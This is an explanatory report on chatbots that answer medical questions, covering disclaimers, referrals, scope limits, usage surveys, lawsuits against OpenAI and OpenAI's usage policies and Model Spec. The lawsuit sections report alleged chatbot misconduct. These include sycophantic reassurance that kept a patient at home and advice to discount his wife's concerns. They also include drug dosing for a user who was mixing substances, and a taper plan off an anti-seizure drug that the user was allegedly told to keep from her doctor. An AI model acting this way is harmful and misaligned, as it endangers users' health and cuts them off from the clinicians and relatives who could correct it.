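# Chatbots that give medical advice but are not intended as medical tools: disclaimers, limits of use and patient harm

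## Chatbots that answer medical questions without being medical tools

General-purpose chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, are conversational AI systems that companies offer for use on any topic. They answer questions about health, although their makers say they are no substitute for a doctor. According to OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026), more than 40 million people ask ChatGPT healthcare questions every day. Some are doctors and nurses, but most are presumably lay users, meaning people without clinical training who ask about their own or someone else's health.

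A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that has learned statistical patterns from a very large body of text. The model uses the conversation so far to compute how likely each possible next word or word fragment is, picks one with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. Because of this randomness, the same question can get different answers. Developers train the model further on examples and scores of good and bad answers, which makes useful replies more likely and dangerous ones less likely. Many chatbots can also search the web or read files that the user uploads. However, a chatbot cannot examine a patient. It depends on what the user provides, and a lay user may not know which details matter.

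Before the user's first message, the model usually receives a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the user normally does not see. It can be as short as "You are a helpful assistant", the entire prompt Reis (2026) used in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* when putting real patients' questions to four models. That prompt was meant to resemble ordinary use. A system prompt can also be several pages long and tell the model to avoid questions about doses or to give the emergency number when somebody reports chest pain. Models mostly follow such instructions, but not always.

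The deployer, the organisation that puts a model in front of users, writes the system prompt. The developer is the organisation that builds or trains the model. OpenAI is both for ChatGPT. For Oracle Clinical Assist, a program that drafts doctors' visit notes using OpenAI's models, OpenAI is the developer and Oracle the deployer. The deployer decides who uses the model, under what name and with what instructions, but the model's default behaviour is set by the developer. A deployer can also be a university group that puts a prototype online to show what it can do. Such a demonstration system reaches the public without the testing a medical service would need.

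### One complaint, five kinds of answer

A person whose calf has been sore for two days and who now gets out of breath on the stairs may have a pulled muscle and a cold. They may instead have a clot in a deep vein of the leg, part of which has broken off and lodged in the lungs. This blockage in the lungs is called a pulmonary embolism, and it can kill within hours. The person can ask a chatbot about these symptoms in different ways, which call for very different responses.

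| What the person types | Kind of answer | What the answer has to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "What is a blood clot in the leg?" | General information | Explain the condition in words that would suit anyone who asked |
| "I'm 52, I take hormone tablets and I had a long flight on Friday. Does that matter for my calf?" | Tailored advice | Fit a recommendation to this person's symptoms, history or medicines |
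| "My calf hurts and I'm out of breath. Can it wait until Monday?" | Triage | Decide how urgently the person needs care, and where |
| "What have I got?" | Diagnosis | Name the cause of the symptoms |
| "My husband has blood thinners in the cupboard. How many should I take?" | Treatment instructions | Say what to take or do, and how much |

The boundaries between these rows are not firm, and a user can move from the top row to the bottom in five messages. Triage, diagnosis and treatment instructions are all tailored advice once they concern one person. Even a reply that fits the top row can lead a user to a conclusion about their own health. Someone with a sore calf who asks what a clot feels like will compare the reply with their own leg and draw a conclusion, whether or not the chatbot offered one.

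For this person the triage question matters most, because they can go to a hospital tonight without knowing which disease they have. Reis sorts patients' questions into three levels of urgency: symptoms that self-care can manage for now, symptoms that warrant an outpatient visit, and symptoms that need timely or urgent care in person. A sore calf with new breathlessness belongs in the last group. If a chatbot suggests rest and an appointment next week, that is under-triage, meaning it recommends less urgent care than the condition needs. The opposite error sends people with pulled muscles to the emergency department, which takes up their evening and a clinician's time.

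### What people lump together as "the disclaimer"

Suppose the chatbot answers the calf question by saying that it is not a doctor, telling the person to go to an emergency department now, and declining to say how many of the husband's tablets to take. The terms of service, which the person accepted months ago, also state that the company owes nothing for harm resulting from the chatbot's answers. In everyday talk, people call all of this "the disclaimer", although its parts serve different purposes.

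Only the remark about not being a doctor is strictly a disclaimer, meaning a statement that the system is not qualified to give medical advice or must not replace professional care. It is meant to help lay users decide how much to trust everything else the system says. Ideally, it leads to appropriate reliance, where users follow the system when it is right and not when it is wrong. This is hard to achieve with one sentence, especially when the wording is the same for good and bad answers.

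A referral is a recommendation to see a clinician or call emergency services, such as "Go to an emergency department now." It also addresses the user, but it is about the user's condition, not the chatbot's competence. A nurse on a telephone line would use the same words. The referral's value depends on whether it conveys the right level of urgency.

The refusal to name a dose is a scope limit, a restriction on what the system will do that is built into its behaviour. A developer can train one into the model, and a deployer can write one into the system prompt or add a filter around the model. Scope limits also protect users who skip every notice and believe whatever the chatbot tells them, but they withhold the same information from people who would have used it well.

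The paragraph in the terms of service is a liability clause, a contract term intended to exclude or cap what the provider owes for harm. It is there to protect the company in court and does not make users safer.

Confusing these leads to the wrong fix. In July 2026 a Florida pastor, Scott Winters, sued OpenAI over events similar to the calf example. *ChatGPT advice kept man from seeking medical treatment* (2026), a Reuters report in ARY News, says he alleges that an older ChatGPT model recommended that he limit his movement and stay home, and told him that tenderness in his groin was probably not dangerous. The next day he was in hospital with a pulmonary embolism, according to the lawsuit. The report adds that the chatbot at first advised him to consult a medical professional but later, he claims, stopped offering "those disclaimers". If the claim is true, the "disclaimers" it dropped were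 referrals. Winters also wants the court to order that the chatbot end a conversation when someone needs immediate medical help, which would be a scope limit. Adding "I am not a doctor" to every answer would provide neither a referral nor a scope limit.

Researchers also blur the line between disclaimers and advice to seek care, sometimes for good reasons. Reis scores each answer by the highest step it reaches on a five-step scale: no notice of any kind, a general disclaimer such as "I am not a doctor", advice to see a doctor if the symptoms persist or get worse, plain advice to see a doctor, and advice to seek help urgently. This works for measuring how firmly a chatbot steers people towards care. But an answer with both a disclaimer and an urgent referral counts only as an urgent referral, so readers cannot tell from the scores how many answers carried a disclaimer.

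### How many people ask, and what they ask for

The figure of 40 million people a day comes from OpenAI's own analysis of its traffic. The company also reported in January 2026 that one in four of its more than 800 million regular users, or over 200 million people, asks about healthcare in a given week, and that more than 5% of all messages are about it. *Introducing ChatGPT Health*, a second OpenAI page from that month, says over 230 million people a week ask "health and wellness" questions. By July the weekly number had passed 300 million, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*. These counts depend on what OpenAI classes as health, and the January report includes insurance claims and medical bills as well as symptoms.

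Independent surveys also find large-scale use, at least in the United States. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, surveyed 3,488 adults in June 2026 for the Pew Research Center, and 34% said they use chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons. KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, polled 1,343 adults around the start of March and found that 32% had turned to AI for physical or mental health advice in the past year. *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*, by Raynes and Maese, reports a share of 25% from a larger survey by Gallup and the West Health organisation in late 2025. The questions differ, so the three numbers do not form a trend. KFF (2026) did measure a trend in a later poll, in May 2026, by repeating a question from June 2024. The share of adults using AI for health information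 at least monthly had risen from 17% to 29%.

People's reported uses of chatbots cover most of the rows in the table above. In the Pew survey, 25% of all adults said they use chatbots to figure out what is causing symptoms, which amounts to diagnosis. Another 15% use them to help decide whether to see a doctor, which is triage; the figure in KFF's March poll was 16%. A ChatGPT user quoted by PBS said, "It'll let me know if something's serious or not." In the Pew survey, 22% of adults use chatbots to look for information about treatments, 22% to learn more about a doctor's diagnosis and 20% to get help with lab results.

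### What people gain

People use AI for health mainly because it is quick. Among those who had done so, 65% told KFF that wanting quick information or support was a major reason. The cost of seeing a provider was a major reason for 19%, and having no regular provider or being unable to get an appointment was one for 18%. Among users under 30, that last figure was 38%.

The typical user has access to medical care. Kikuchi and colleagues found that 48% of upper-income adults and 28% of lower-income adults used chatbots for health. Income matters more for whether the chatbot replaces a doctor's visit. In the Gallup survey, 32% of those in households earning under $24,000 a year said they had used AI because they could not pay for a doctor's visit, compared with 2% in households earning $180,000 or more. A poor user with a sore calf may therefore be deciding whether to see a doctor at all, and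 the chatbot's answer then matters much more than it would to a well-off user preparing for an appointment.

People also often ask chatbots about health when they live far from a hospital or when clinics are closed. OpenAI found an average of more than 580,000 healthcare messages a week coming from parts of the United States more than 30 minutes' drive from a general hospital. It also reports that seven in ten health conversations take place outside clinic hours, which it defines as 8am to 5pm. An even spread of questions around the clock would give about the same result, because clinics on this definition are closed for 73% of the week if weekends count as closed.

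Patients often receive test results before anyone has explained them, and 28% of KFF's AI health users called this a major reason for turning to a chatbot. About 41% had uploaded personal medical information such as results or doctors' notes. Others value the privacy, and 18% of adults in the Pew survey use chatbots for health information they are uncomfortable talking about. Raynes and Maese report that 46% of users felt more confident when talking with a provider and 22% said AI had helped them identify a problem earlier.

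These are all users' own impressions. In the Pew survey, 95% of users found the information at least somewhat helpful, but a confident wrong answer can also feel helpful. KFF's later poll found that 44% of adults were not confident they could tell whether health information from a chatbot was true. In the Gallup survey, 11% of recent users said AI had recommended something they believed was unsafe. The gains look real and widespread, particularly for understanding results and preparing for visits, but satisfaction scores are weak evidence of how often the advice was right.

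### Described as non-medical, used as medical

OpenAI's January report includes an example of triage. Ayrin Santoso, in San Francisco, used ChatGPT after her mother in Indonesia suddenly lost vision. The family blamed fatigue, but when Santoso typed in the symptoms, ChatGPT warned of a dangerous rise in blood pressure and a possible stroke. A blood pressure reading supported the warning, and her mother sought hospital admission. She has since recovered most of the sight in the affected eye. The report also describes tailored advice given to Rich Kaplan, who has a rare clotting disease. He had ChatGPT review his medication list, and it flagged kidney risks and possible interactions. OpenAI chose both stories, so they illustrate what the company regards as good use but give no idea of how often ChatGPT misses a stroke.

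The same company described its health feature that month as "supporting, not replacing, care from clinicians". When Winters sued, its spokesperson Drew Pusateri said that ChatGPT is not a doctor and that nobody should use it as a substitute for medical care. Many users do treat AI as a supplement, and 58% of those who had asked it about their physical health told KFF that they later followed up with a doctor or other provider. Yet in the Gallup survey, 14% of recent users said that AI information or advice had led them to skip a visit to a provider in the past 30 days. Some of those visits were surely unnecessary, and skipping them was a gain. But skipping a visit can be dangerous for a person with a clot in the leg, who may not be able to tell that the visit is needed.

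The central difficulty with chatbots that answer medical questions without being medical tools is that the maker describes the product as something other than medical care but knows from its own message data that very large numbers of people use it for medical purposes. Lawyers ask what the product's intended use is, meaning the purpose for which the law infers the maker offers it. Whoever sets the limits of use has a more immediate problem, because someone with a sore calf will ask the chatbot about it on a Sunday night without having read the terms.

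## How a chatbot's answer can injure someone

A chatbot's bad answer about a sore calf injures someone only if the person believes it and takes a pill or stays at home because of it. The calf also has to contain a clot rather than a pulled muscle. The best-known cases of injury come from lawsuits against OpenAI. In these cases there is often a fair record of what ChatGPT wrote, less evidence of why the person followed it, and very little evidence of what would have happened otherwise.

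Most of the facts in these lawsuits come from complaints, the documents plaintiffs file to open a case. A complaint gives one side's account before any court has tested it.

### Reassurance that keeps someone at home

Scott Winters, the pastor with the pulmonary embolism, had used ChatGPT for about a year before he fell ill. His lawyers quote many of the messages, often with dates, in Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026), and the quotes show how the answers changed. He started in June 2024 with impersonal questions about his bowel and prostate conditions. On 16 October he asked why the top of his thigh went numb. ChatGPT listed possible causes, explained when to seek medical attention and said it was important to consult a healthcare provider.

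In February 2025 he asked ChatGPT whether his prostate blood test results fitted his diagnosis. ChatGPT replied that such results were "not typically expected" with that diagnosis and offered to help with a treatment plan. The complaint alleges that this reply contained no referral. If so, it should have included one, because unexpected results like these should be investigated.

The dizzy spells began on 4 June 2025. Winters typed in his blood pressure readings, and ChatGPT mentioned a neurologist in passing but said his vital signs were normal. Four days later a worse spell forced him to abandon a sermon. Paramedics examined him and said he appeared stable. ChatGPT advised him to "take it easy" and then diagnosed dysautonomia, a malfunction of the nerves that regulate functions such as blood pressure and heart rate. On 10 June he could not stand up and crawled to the bathroom. He sent ChatGPT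 a photograph from the floor showing the distance to his recliner and asked how to get back. According to the complaint, ChatGPT told him how to scoot across the floor and did not tell him to get help.

Winters spent the following weeks mostly in the recliner. According to the complaint, a message told him that his condition would count as serious only after another eight to ten "episodes". The reassurance about his tender groin came shortly before 13 July, when he called 911 with chest pain and shortness of breath. Doctors found massive clots in both lungs and concluded that lack of movement had caused them.

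ChatGPT displayed a small disclaimer throughout that it can make mistakes and that users should check important information. The disclaimer was the same for the good answer about the thigh and the bad one about the groin. The referrals, which could have helped, had mostly stopped.

According to the complaint, the paramedics also saw no emergency on 8 June, when he could still stand, and his doctors thought that a series of smaller embolisms might have caused the earlier dizziness. If the doctors were right, resting in the recliner did not start the clotting. That would weaken the claim that advice to rest caused the illness, but it would strengthen the claim that advice to stay at home delayed its discovery, since a scan in June might have found the clots while they were small. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Reuters, in the report that ARY News carried, that treating chatbots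 as "the whole story" behind people's medical decisions oversimplifies a bigger problem.

### Instructions that are dangerous to follow

In the autumn of 2023, Sam Nelson, a student, asked ChatGPT how much kratom, a herbal substance with opioid-like effects, makes a strong dose. ChatGPT refused to answer, according to Gizmodo's *Family Sues OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT’s Advice Led to Son’s Overdose Death*, so its scope limit worked in this case. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026) reports that Nelson's parents sued OpenAI in May 2026, alleging that an updated model began coaching him through drug use in 2024. They say ChatGPT kept giving him tips even after it had stored a note that he had "a major substance abuse and polysubstance abuse problem".

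In the early hours of 31 May 2025, Nelson, then 19, had been drinking, had taken a lot of kratom and felt sick. He asked whether Xanax, an anti-anxiety medicine, would help. By the parents' account, ChatGPT warned that the combination could be dangerous, then said Xanax could "smooth out" his high and gave him dosages. It also suggested adding Benadryl, an antihistamine that causes drowsiness, and urged him to go to a "dark, quiet room", according to Futurism's *Not a Doctor*. It never told him to get medical help. His mother found him dead the next day. A toxicology report concluded that alcohol, Xanax and kratom had probably stopped his breathing.

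Nelson did get a warning, but it came in the same exchange as a dose, which was the part he could use. News reports and the family's lawyers describe this warning differently. CBS News' *Their son died of a drug overdose after consulting ChatGPT* reports that the parents allege ChatGPT called the mixture safe. In Tech Justice Law's press release *Parents Sue OpenAI After ChatGPT Medical Advice Results in Overdose Death*, one of the family's lawyers complains that there was no warning that the mix "could be fatal". ChatGPT could have called the mix risky without saying that it could be fatal. Anyone judging whether the limit worked would need the exact words of the exchange in their original order.

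Nelson also had a reason to follow the answers. He once assured his mother that ChatGPT could see "everything on the Internet" and so "had to be right", according to Ars Technica's *Will I be OK?* (2026). OpenAI called the death heartbreaking and said he had used an earlier version of ChatGPT that is no longer available. It added that the current safeguards are designed to identify distress, handle harmful requests safely and guide users to real-world help.

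The best medical evidence of an injury comes from a peer-reviewed case report on a single patient. As Gizmodo notes, doctors reported in August 2025 on a man who became temporarily psychotic after following diet advice from ChatGPT. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old who wanted to remove chloride from his diet and, after consulting ChatGPT, replaced his table salt with sodium bromide for three months. Bromide accumulates in the body and disturbs the brain, and he arrived at the hospital convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. He recovered with treatment.

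The doctors never saw the patient's conversation. When they asked an older ChatGPT model what could replace chloride, its suggestions included bromide. The answer included a remark that context matters, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know. Bromide replaces chloride in some cleaning products, so the answer might have suited someone making a cleaner, but it was dangerous for someone preparing food. Asking the user about the purpose could have shown which use was intended.

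Many risky instructions presumably hurt nobody. Winters's lawyers allege that ChatGPT encouraged him to take two antidepressants together, with little warning and no suggestion to ask a pharmacist. His doctors, however, attributed the embolism to immobility, not to the pills.

### Help with stopping a medicine

Bowen Wan, of Seattle, had taken lamotrigine, an anti-seizure medicine, for several years. According to WPXI's *Family sues OpenAI, CEO Sam Altman over woman’s death* (2026), she learned that her job was being cut and feared that her trouble with memory and speech would make it hard to find another. She asked ChatGPT to help her reduce the dose. It allegedly drew up a schedule to take her off the drug in about 25 days, and later sped it up. Her parents allege that she went from 400 milligrams a day to zero.

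This request sounds reasonable, so a chatbot can easily get it wrong. Side effects are a real problem, and people do come off medicines. But someone whose drug prevents seizures notices the side effects every day and can't feel the benefit. A chatbot that only supplies a schedule for stopping skips the decision of whether to stop, which depends on her history and on what could replace the drug. Her doctor was in a far better position to judge both.

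According to the complaint, she had seizures and other symptoms as the dose fell. ChatGPT allegedly described these symptoms as belonging to her recovery, and once recommended that she keep the plan from her doctor. She died on 12 February 2026, and her parents sued in October.

Wan's chat logs show that she asked ChatGPT about her concerns with the taper at least 158 times, according to New York Times reporting relayed by WPXI. ChatGPT occasionally told her to talk to her doctors and trust them, but mostly it did not. Even if 95% of replies had included a referral, about eight of the 158 would have lacked one, and a user who wanted to continue could have relied on those eight. Asking about the same plan so many times is also a sign of worry, which a safeguard that checks only the latest message would not detect.

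The medical examiner gave the cause of death as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy, a diagnosis used when a person with epilepsy dies suddenly and nothing else explains it. Uncontrolled seizures raise the risk, but these deaths also happen to people who take their medicine. It is therefore plausible that the taper contributed, but nobody can confirm this from the body. EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026) notes that the parents' claim about the taper has not been tested in court.

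### Agreement with what the user hopes to hear

Wan hoped that she could stop her drug, and Winters had decided to stay away from the hospital. ChatGPT allegedly gave both of them reasons to do so. Researchers call this sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. It probably comes in part from training. People who score answers tend to prefer the ones that agree with them, so training on their scores makes the model more likely to agree with users.

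David Rosenthal's lawsuit suggests that advising users to see a doctor may not prevent harm. Rosenthal, a 39-year-old man from Washington, alleges that ChatGPT helped him choose medications for his mental health and told him how much to take, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice*, published in October 2026. He already had a doctor, and he says ChatGPT reassured him when he chose to ignore that doctor. He was in hospital with mental health problems in 2025, soon after he started consulting ChatGPT. The timing is weak evidence that the chatbot harmed him, since people who ask for help with psychiatric medicines are often already unwell. But if his account is accurate, advice to see a doctor would have changed little, because he needed to hear that the doctor he already had might be right.

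Winters's messages also show ChatGPT sycophantically siding with him against the people around him. When he wrote that members of his church thought he was crazy for not going to the hospital, ChatGPT called his choice "incredibly brave". The day after the embolism, he was resisting the rehabilitation programme his doctors had recommended, and wrote that his wife, a registered nurse, would make him go. ChatGPT allegedly answered that her opinion "may not be safe for your unique situation". Relatives and friends often notice when somebody is getting worse, and replies like these encourage the patient to discount their concerns.

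According to the complaint, ChatGPT also appealed to his faith, describing his recovery exercises as "a form of worship" and telling him that fear is not always the voice of God. These are strong reasons to a pastor, but they have no bearing on whether he had a clot.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model that both Winters and Nelson were using, because the update had made ChatGPT too flattering. The company admitted in a blog post, which Tech Justice Law quotes, that GPT-4o had "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous". But Nelson died a month after the withdrawal, and Winters's dizzy spells began a few days later. If the quoted messages are accurate, GPT-4o was still too supportive after OpenAI withdrew the update.

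A chatbot can strengthen a wish that a patient already has, such as the wish to refuse treatment. Genetic Literacy Project's *Relying on your doctor or AI miracle cure, death and debilitation?* (2026) reprints parts of a New York Times story about Joe, a man in Seattle with cancer. He repeatedly questioned several AI tools and came away confident that declining treatment was the obvious choice. He was already sceptical of doctors, and according to the newspaper he might have refused anyway. His son Ben put some of it down to "my father's own psychology". In such a case, even the family can find it hard to be certain how much the chatbots contributed.

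### Why the cautions faded

ChatGPT's limits allegedly worked at first for both Winters and Nelson, but later failed. Winters's complaint links the failure to how long he used ChatGPT, alleging that he got fewer referrals over time. Nelson's parents blame a new model.

A long conversation can plausibly make a chatbot less likely to mention a doctor, because a model continues whatever text it is given. After forty replies that discuss dizziness without mentioning a doctor, another such reply is likely. The system prompt also makes up a smaller share of the text as the conversation grows. If the model suggests "dysautonomia" as an early guess, it may treat that guess weeks later as an established fact about the patient.

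Starting a new conversation may not help, because ChatGPT has a memory feature that carries details from one chat to the next. OpenAI introduced one version in September 2024 and a broader one, which draws on past chats automatically, in April 2025. Winters left memory on, which was the default. The stored notes described him as "faith-centered" and recorded that he tracked everything meticulously, and the tone of the answers he received closely matched this description. Nelson's notes allegedly included his drug problem, but this apparently did not make the answers he received more careful. Memory could in principle support a safeguard, but in these two accounts it mainly personalised the answers.

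Even so, the fading in Winters's case has other possible explanations. OpenAI updated GPT-4o several times in the first months of 2025. His questions also changed, from why a thigh goes numb to what he should do next. The complaint includes a graph of his requests for personal advice and the referrals he received, but his lawyers decided what to count. To separate the causes, someone would have to ask the same model the same question early and late in a conversation.

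Whoever maintains the limits needs to know the cause, because the remedies differ. If an update removed a refusal, developers can catch similar changes by repeating old questions on every new version before release. If long conversations weaken the chatbot's cautions, that check will miss the problem because each question starts a new conversation. *She trusted ChatGPT with her medication decisions. It cost her everything* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Wan averaged more than 1,500 messages a week in 2025, or over 200 a day. Developers can learn little from single-question tests about the answers such a user will see.

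### Why the cases give no rate

The five main cases have different gaps in their evidence:

| Case | What the chatbot wrote | Whether the person acted on it | Whether that caused the injury |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Winters | His lawyers quote many messages | He stayed in the recliner, but dizziness also kept him there | Doctors blamed immobility; smaller clots may have come first |
| Nelson | His parents' lawyers quote messages; accounts of the warning differ | Toxicology found the drugs | The mixture probably killed him, and it included alcohol |
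| Wan | The New York Times reported on the logs | Her parents allege that she cut her dose to zero | Plausible, but the cause of death leaves it open |
| Rosenthal | His own allegation | His own allegation | Mostly timing |
| Bromide patient | The doctors never saw the conversation | He told them so | Doctors diagnosed bromide poisoning |

The evidence in the bromide case is strongest for the injury and weakest for the conversation with the chatbot, while in Wan's case it is nearly the reverse. Together, the two cases are strong evidence that people get hurt after following a chatbot's medical advice, but they cannot show how often this happens.

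The rate of injury can't be calculated because there is a usable count of uses but not of injuries. Dividing four lawsuits by ChatGPT's daily health traffic would give a figure close to zero, but it would be meaningless, since most people who waited too long to get care because of a chatbot will never sue. Some will never know that the chatbot contributed, and their relatives may not think to check the chat history. Gizmodo cites a New York Times count of over a dozen other lawsuits against OpenAI and similar companies, but this doesn't help much either. It is a count of court filings, and those lawsuits allege that chatbots contributed to suicides, murders and other dangerous situations, so wrong medical advice is at most a part of it.

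Rescues go uncounted too. Bethany Crystal, who runs a consulting business in New York, woke from a nap with red spots all over her legs and asked ChatGPT about them. She tells the story in a video that WYSU's *ChatGPT saved my life* (2026) presents as one of a growing number of accounts of lifesaving advice. Her story and Winters's are equally weak evidence of what usually happens. OpenAI is much better placed to find out because it has the conversations. It could have clinicians read a random sample and count the cases of under-triage. That wouldn't count injuries, but it would be a far better start than anecdotes.

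Lawyers also choose quotations that help their client, and here they had a year of chats to choose from. Tech Justice Law and the Social Media Victims Law Center represent both Winters and Nelson's parents, so some of the similarity between the two stories may come from how the lawyers tell them. The Winters complaint also seems to contain passages written for other suits. It refers to a "fatal injury", although he survived, and to delusional convictions that play no part in his story. These problems don't make the dated messages false, but they are a reason to give the narrative around them less weight than the messages themselves.

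OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026. The company emphasizes this, reasonably, since a newer model may answer the groin question quite differently. But lawsuits always lag behind the injuries. Nelson's parents sued almost a year after his death, Winters a year after his embolism, and Wan's parents eight months after she died. By the time someone files a complaint about a model's answers, the developer has often replaced the model, and millions of people are asking its successor the same questions.

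## Stating what the chatbot is for

A company can state a chatbot's limits in a contract, rules for customers, a published description of how the model should behave, a line on the screen and advertising. OpenAI uses all five. Lay users mostly see the line on the screen and the advertising, which are also the vaguest about health.

| Where the limit is written | Who mostly reads it | Whom it binds | Effect on the model's answers |
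| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Terms of use and service terms | Lawyers and business customers | The customer and OpenAI | None |
| Usage policies | Deployers and their lawyers | Everyone who uses OpenAI's services | Indirect: OpenAI can cut off an account |
| Model Spec, the rules for model behaviour | Deployers, researchers, journalists | Nobody by contract, but OpenAI trains its models towards it | Direct but imperfect |
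| On-screen notice | Lay users | Nobody | None |
| Marketing | Lay users | Nobody by contract, though a court may use it as evidence of intended use | None, but it influences what people ask |

The top row matters mainly in disputes, since the contract doesn't change what the chatbot tells a person with a sore calf. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), which the company updated on 13 November, prevail wherever they conflict with the customer's main agreement.

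### A rule for customers, mistaken for a ban

On 29 October 2025 OpenAI replaced its separate rules for different products with one list of prohibited uses. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) barred customers from using its services to provide "tailored advice that requires a license" without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional.

Within days, people on social media claimed that ChatGPT would no longer answer medical or legal questions. Roth's *No, ChatGPT hasn’t added a ban on giving legal and health advice* reported that a since-deleted post by Kalshi, a prediction market, helped to spread the claim. Some professionals believed it too. Law360's *OpenAI Sets Policy Against Legal, Medical Advice* told lawyers that individuals could not use the products to provide "any legal or medical advice", omitting that the policy covered only advice that requires a licence and is given without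 a licensed professional's involvement.

Karan Singhal, who leads OpenAI's work on health AI, denied that the model's behaviour had changed. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT’s behavior on medical and legal topics stays the same*, older policies already contained similar restrictions without the reference to a licence. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* (2025) also describes the update as mostly a change of wording, and notes that ChatGPT still drafted contracts when asked. In *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*, the law firm Baker Donelson explained to its clients that the rules also covered business accounts and that the tools would keep working as before.

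A usage policy restricts the customer, and the model can still produce what the customer has promised not to use it for. The rumour was an easy mistake to make because people naturally assume that a ban on providing advice applies to the chatbot. A deployer who believed the rumour might have concluded that OpenAI's model would now refuse medical questions by itself, and left out safeguards that the product needed.

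The October wording was also unclear about ordinary users. A man who describes his mother's symptoms to ChatGPT and reads her the answer over the phone has arguably used the service to provide tailored medical advice. A woman who asks about her own calf has not, unless the chatbot's answer to her counts as providing advice.

The current version, OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), took effect on 20 November 2026. It prohibits "building or offering AI tools" that give other people tailored advice requiring a licence, again unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. The rule does not apply to the woman or the son, because neither is building a tool. It would apply to a gym that puts a chatbot on its website to adjust members' insulin, or to a university group with a public prototype. OpenAI also added a sentence forbidding customers to state or imply that the AI holds professional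 credentials.

A deployer could easily have missed this, because OpenAI's changelog for the update mentions model training, teenagers, national security and "requirements for high-stakes uses" but does not name the advice rule. The high-stakes rule requires human review before anyone automates actions that materially affect a person's safety or access to services, and it lists medicine as one of the areas covered. It clearly applies to software that cancels appointments or rejects prescription refills, but less clearly to a chatbot that only tells someone to stay at home, since the user still makes the decision.

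The policy does not cover the largest provider of such advice, OpenAI itself. ChatGPT is an AI tool that OpenAI offers to others, but the policy sets conditions for customers, so OpenAI cannot breach it in the way a customer can. Plaintiffs have still used the company's stated limits against it. The Nelson complaint alleges that the granular, personally tailored medical advice he received was contrary to those limits, Bloomberg Law reports. Winters's lawyers allege that ChatGPT sent him several hundred messages of personalised and inaccurate medical advice, according to Tech Justice Law. Both are allegations, but they show that users can read a limit that binds only customers as a promise about the product.

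### What OpenAI tells the model

If OpenAI makes a promise about the product, it is in the Model Spec, its public document on how its models should behave. The version of 27 October 2025 has a rule titled "Provide information without giving regulated advice" (OpenAI, 2025). Under this rule, the model should give users information on medical, legal and financial matters "without providing definitive advice that would be best given by a licensed professional". It should also add a concise disclaimer that it is not a professional in the field, a recommendation to seek qualified help where appropriate, or both.

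OpenAI therefore counts what this reference calls a referral as a disclaimer here, and either one is enough. OpenAI's example contains only a referral. A user gets dizzy on standing up and asks what is wrong. The approved answer explains that blood pressure can drop when a person stands, lists common causes such as dehydration and certain medicines, and suggests getting up slowly. It ends by advising the user to see a doctor if the dizziness is sudden, frequent or severe. OpenAI marks the answer "You have orthostatic hypotension" (the medical name for that drop in pressure) as a violation.

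Winters reported frequent and severe dizziness, and ChatGPT allegedly told him he had dysautonomia. If the complaint quotes ChatGPT correctly, that answer closely resembles the one OpenAI marks as wrong. OpenAI had already published a version of the rule in its February 2025 Model Spec, four months before Winters's dizzy spells began in June, so such an answer would have fallen short of the company's own standard.

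The Spec also treats some disclaimers as failures. In one example, a user asks whether to buy a certain stock, and the chatbot says it is not a licensed adviser, lists a few factors and stops. OpenAI marks this answer as a violation and wants the model to help the user think the decision through instead. In an example about suicide, an answer that opens with "I am not a therapist" is also a violation.

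The usage policy restricts *tailored* advice, while the Spec restricts *definitive* advice, and an answer can be one without the other. For a user with a sore calf, the best thing a chatbot could write is "You take hormone tablets and had a long flight, so a clot is a real possibility, and you should go to a hospital tonight." That answer is tailored to the user but leaves the diagnosis open. "You have orthostatic hypotension" is definitive but hardly tailored. The Spec's rule is much better for the user with the sore calf, because it allows the urgent referral and forbids a confident guess.

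### Who can switch the rule off

OpenAI gives every instruction in the Spec a level of authority, which determines who can override it. OpenAI uses "developer" to mean a customer who builds an application on its models, whom this report calls a "deployer".

| Level | Who can override it | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Root | Nobody, including OpenAI through its messages to the model | Do not encourage self-harm |
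| System | OpenAI only | Rules that vary with the user's age |
| Developer | The deployer, or OpenAI | Give information without regulated advice |
| User | The user or the deployer, by asking explicitly | Be supportive in conversations about mental health |
| Guideline | Anyone, even by implication | Avoid swearing, unless asked to talk like a realistic pirate |

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec labels the medical rule "Developer" and ranks that level above anything a user writes. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz also placed the rule at developer level in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* (thezvi, 2025), but press coverage of the Wan lawsuit described it as a rule that users can override. The next version of the Spec, in force in January 2026, kept the same levels. *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (OpenAI, 2025) presents that revision as an addition of principles for users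 under 18, so the medical rule very probably stayed at developer level. OpenAI revises the Spec often, so a deployer who depends on the label should check the current version.

The Model Spec explicitly ranks its developer-level sections, including the medical rule, above user messages, but the press account's misreading is understandable. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) divides the rules into hard ones, which neither users nor deployers can override, and defaults, which can be changed. Because a developer-level rule is not a hard rule, readers can easily assume that users, as well as deployers, can change it. The October text also contains a sentence that treats user and developer messages as interchangeable when only one kind is present. Read alone, that sentence might let a user switch off the medical rule in a conversation without a deployer's instructions.

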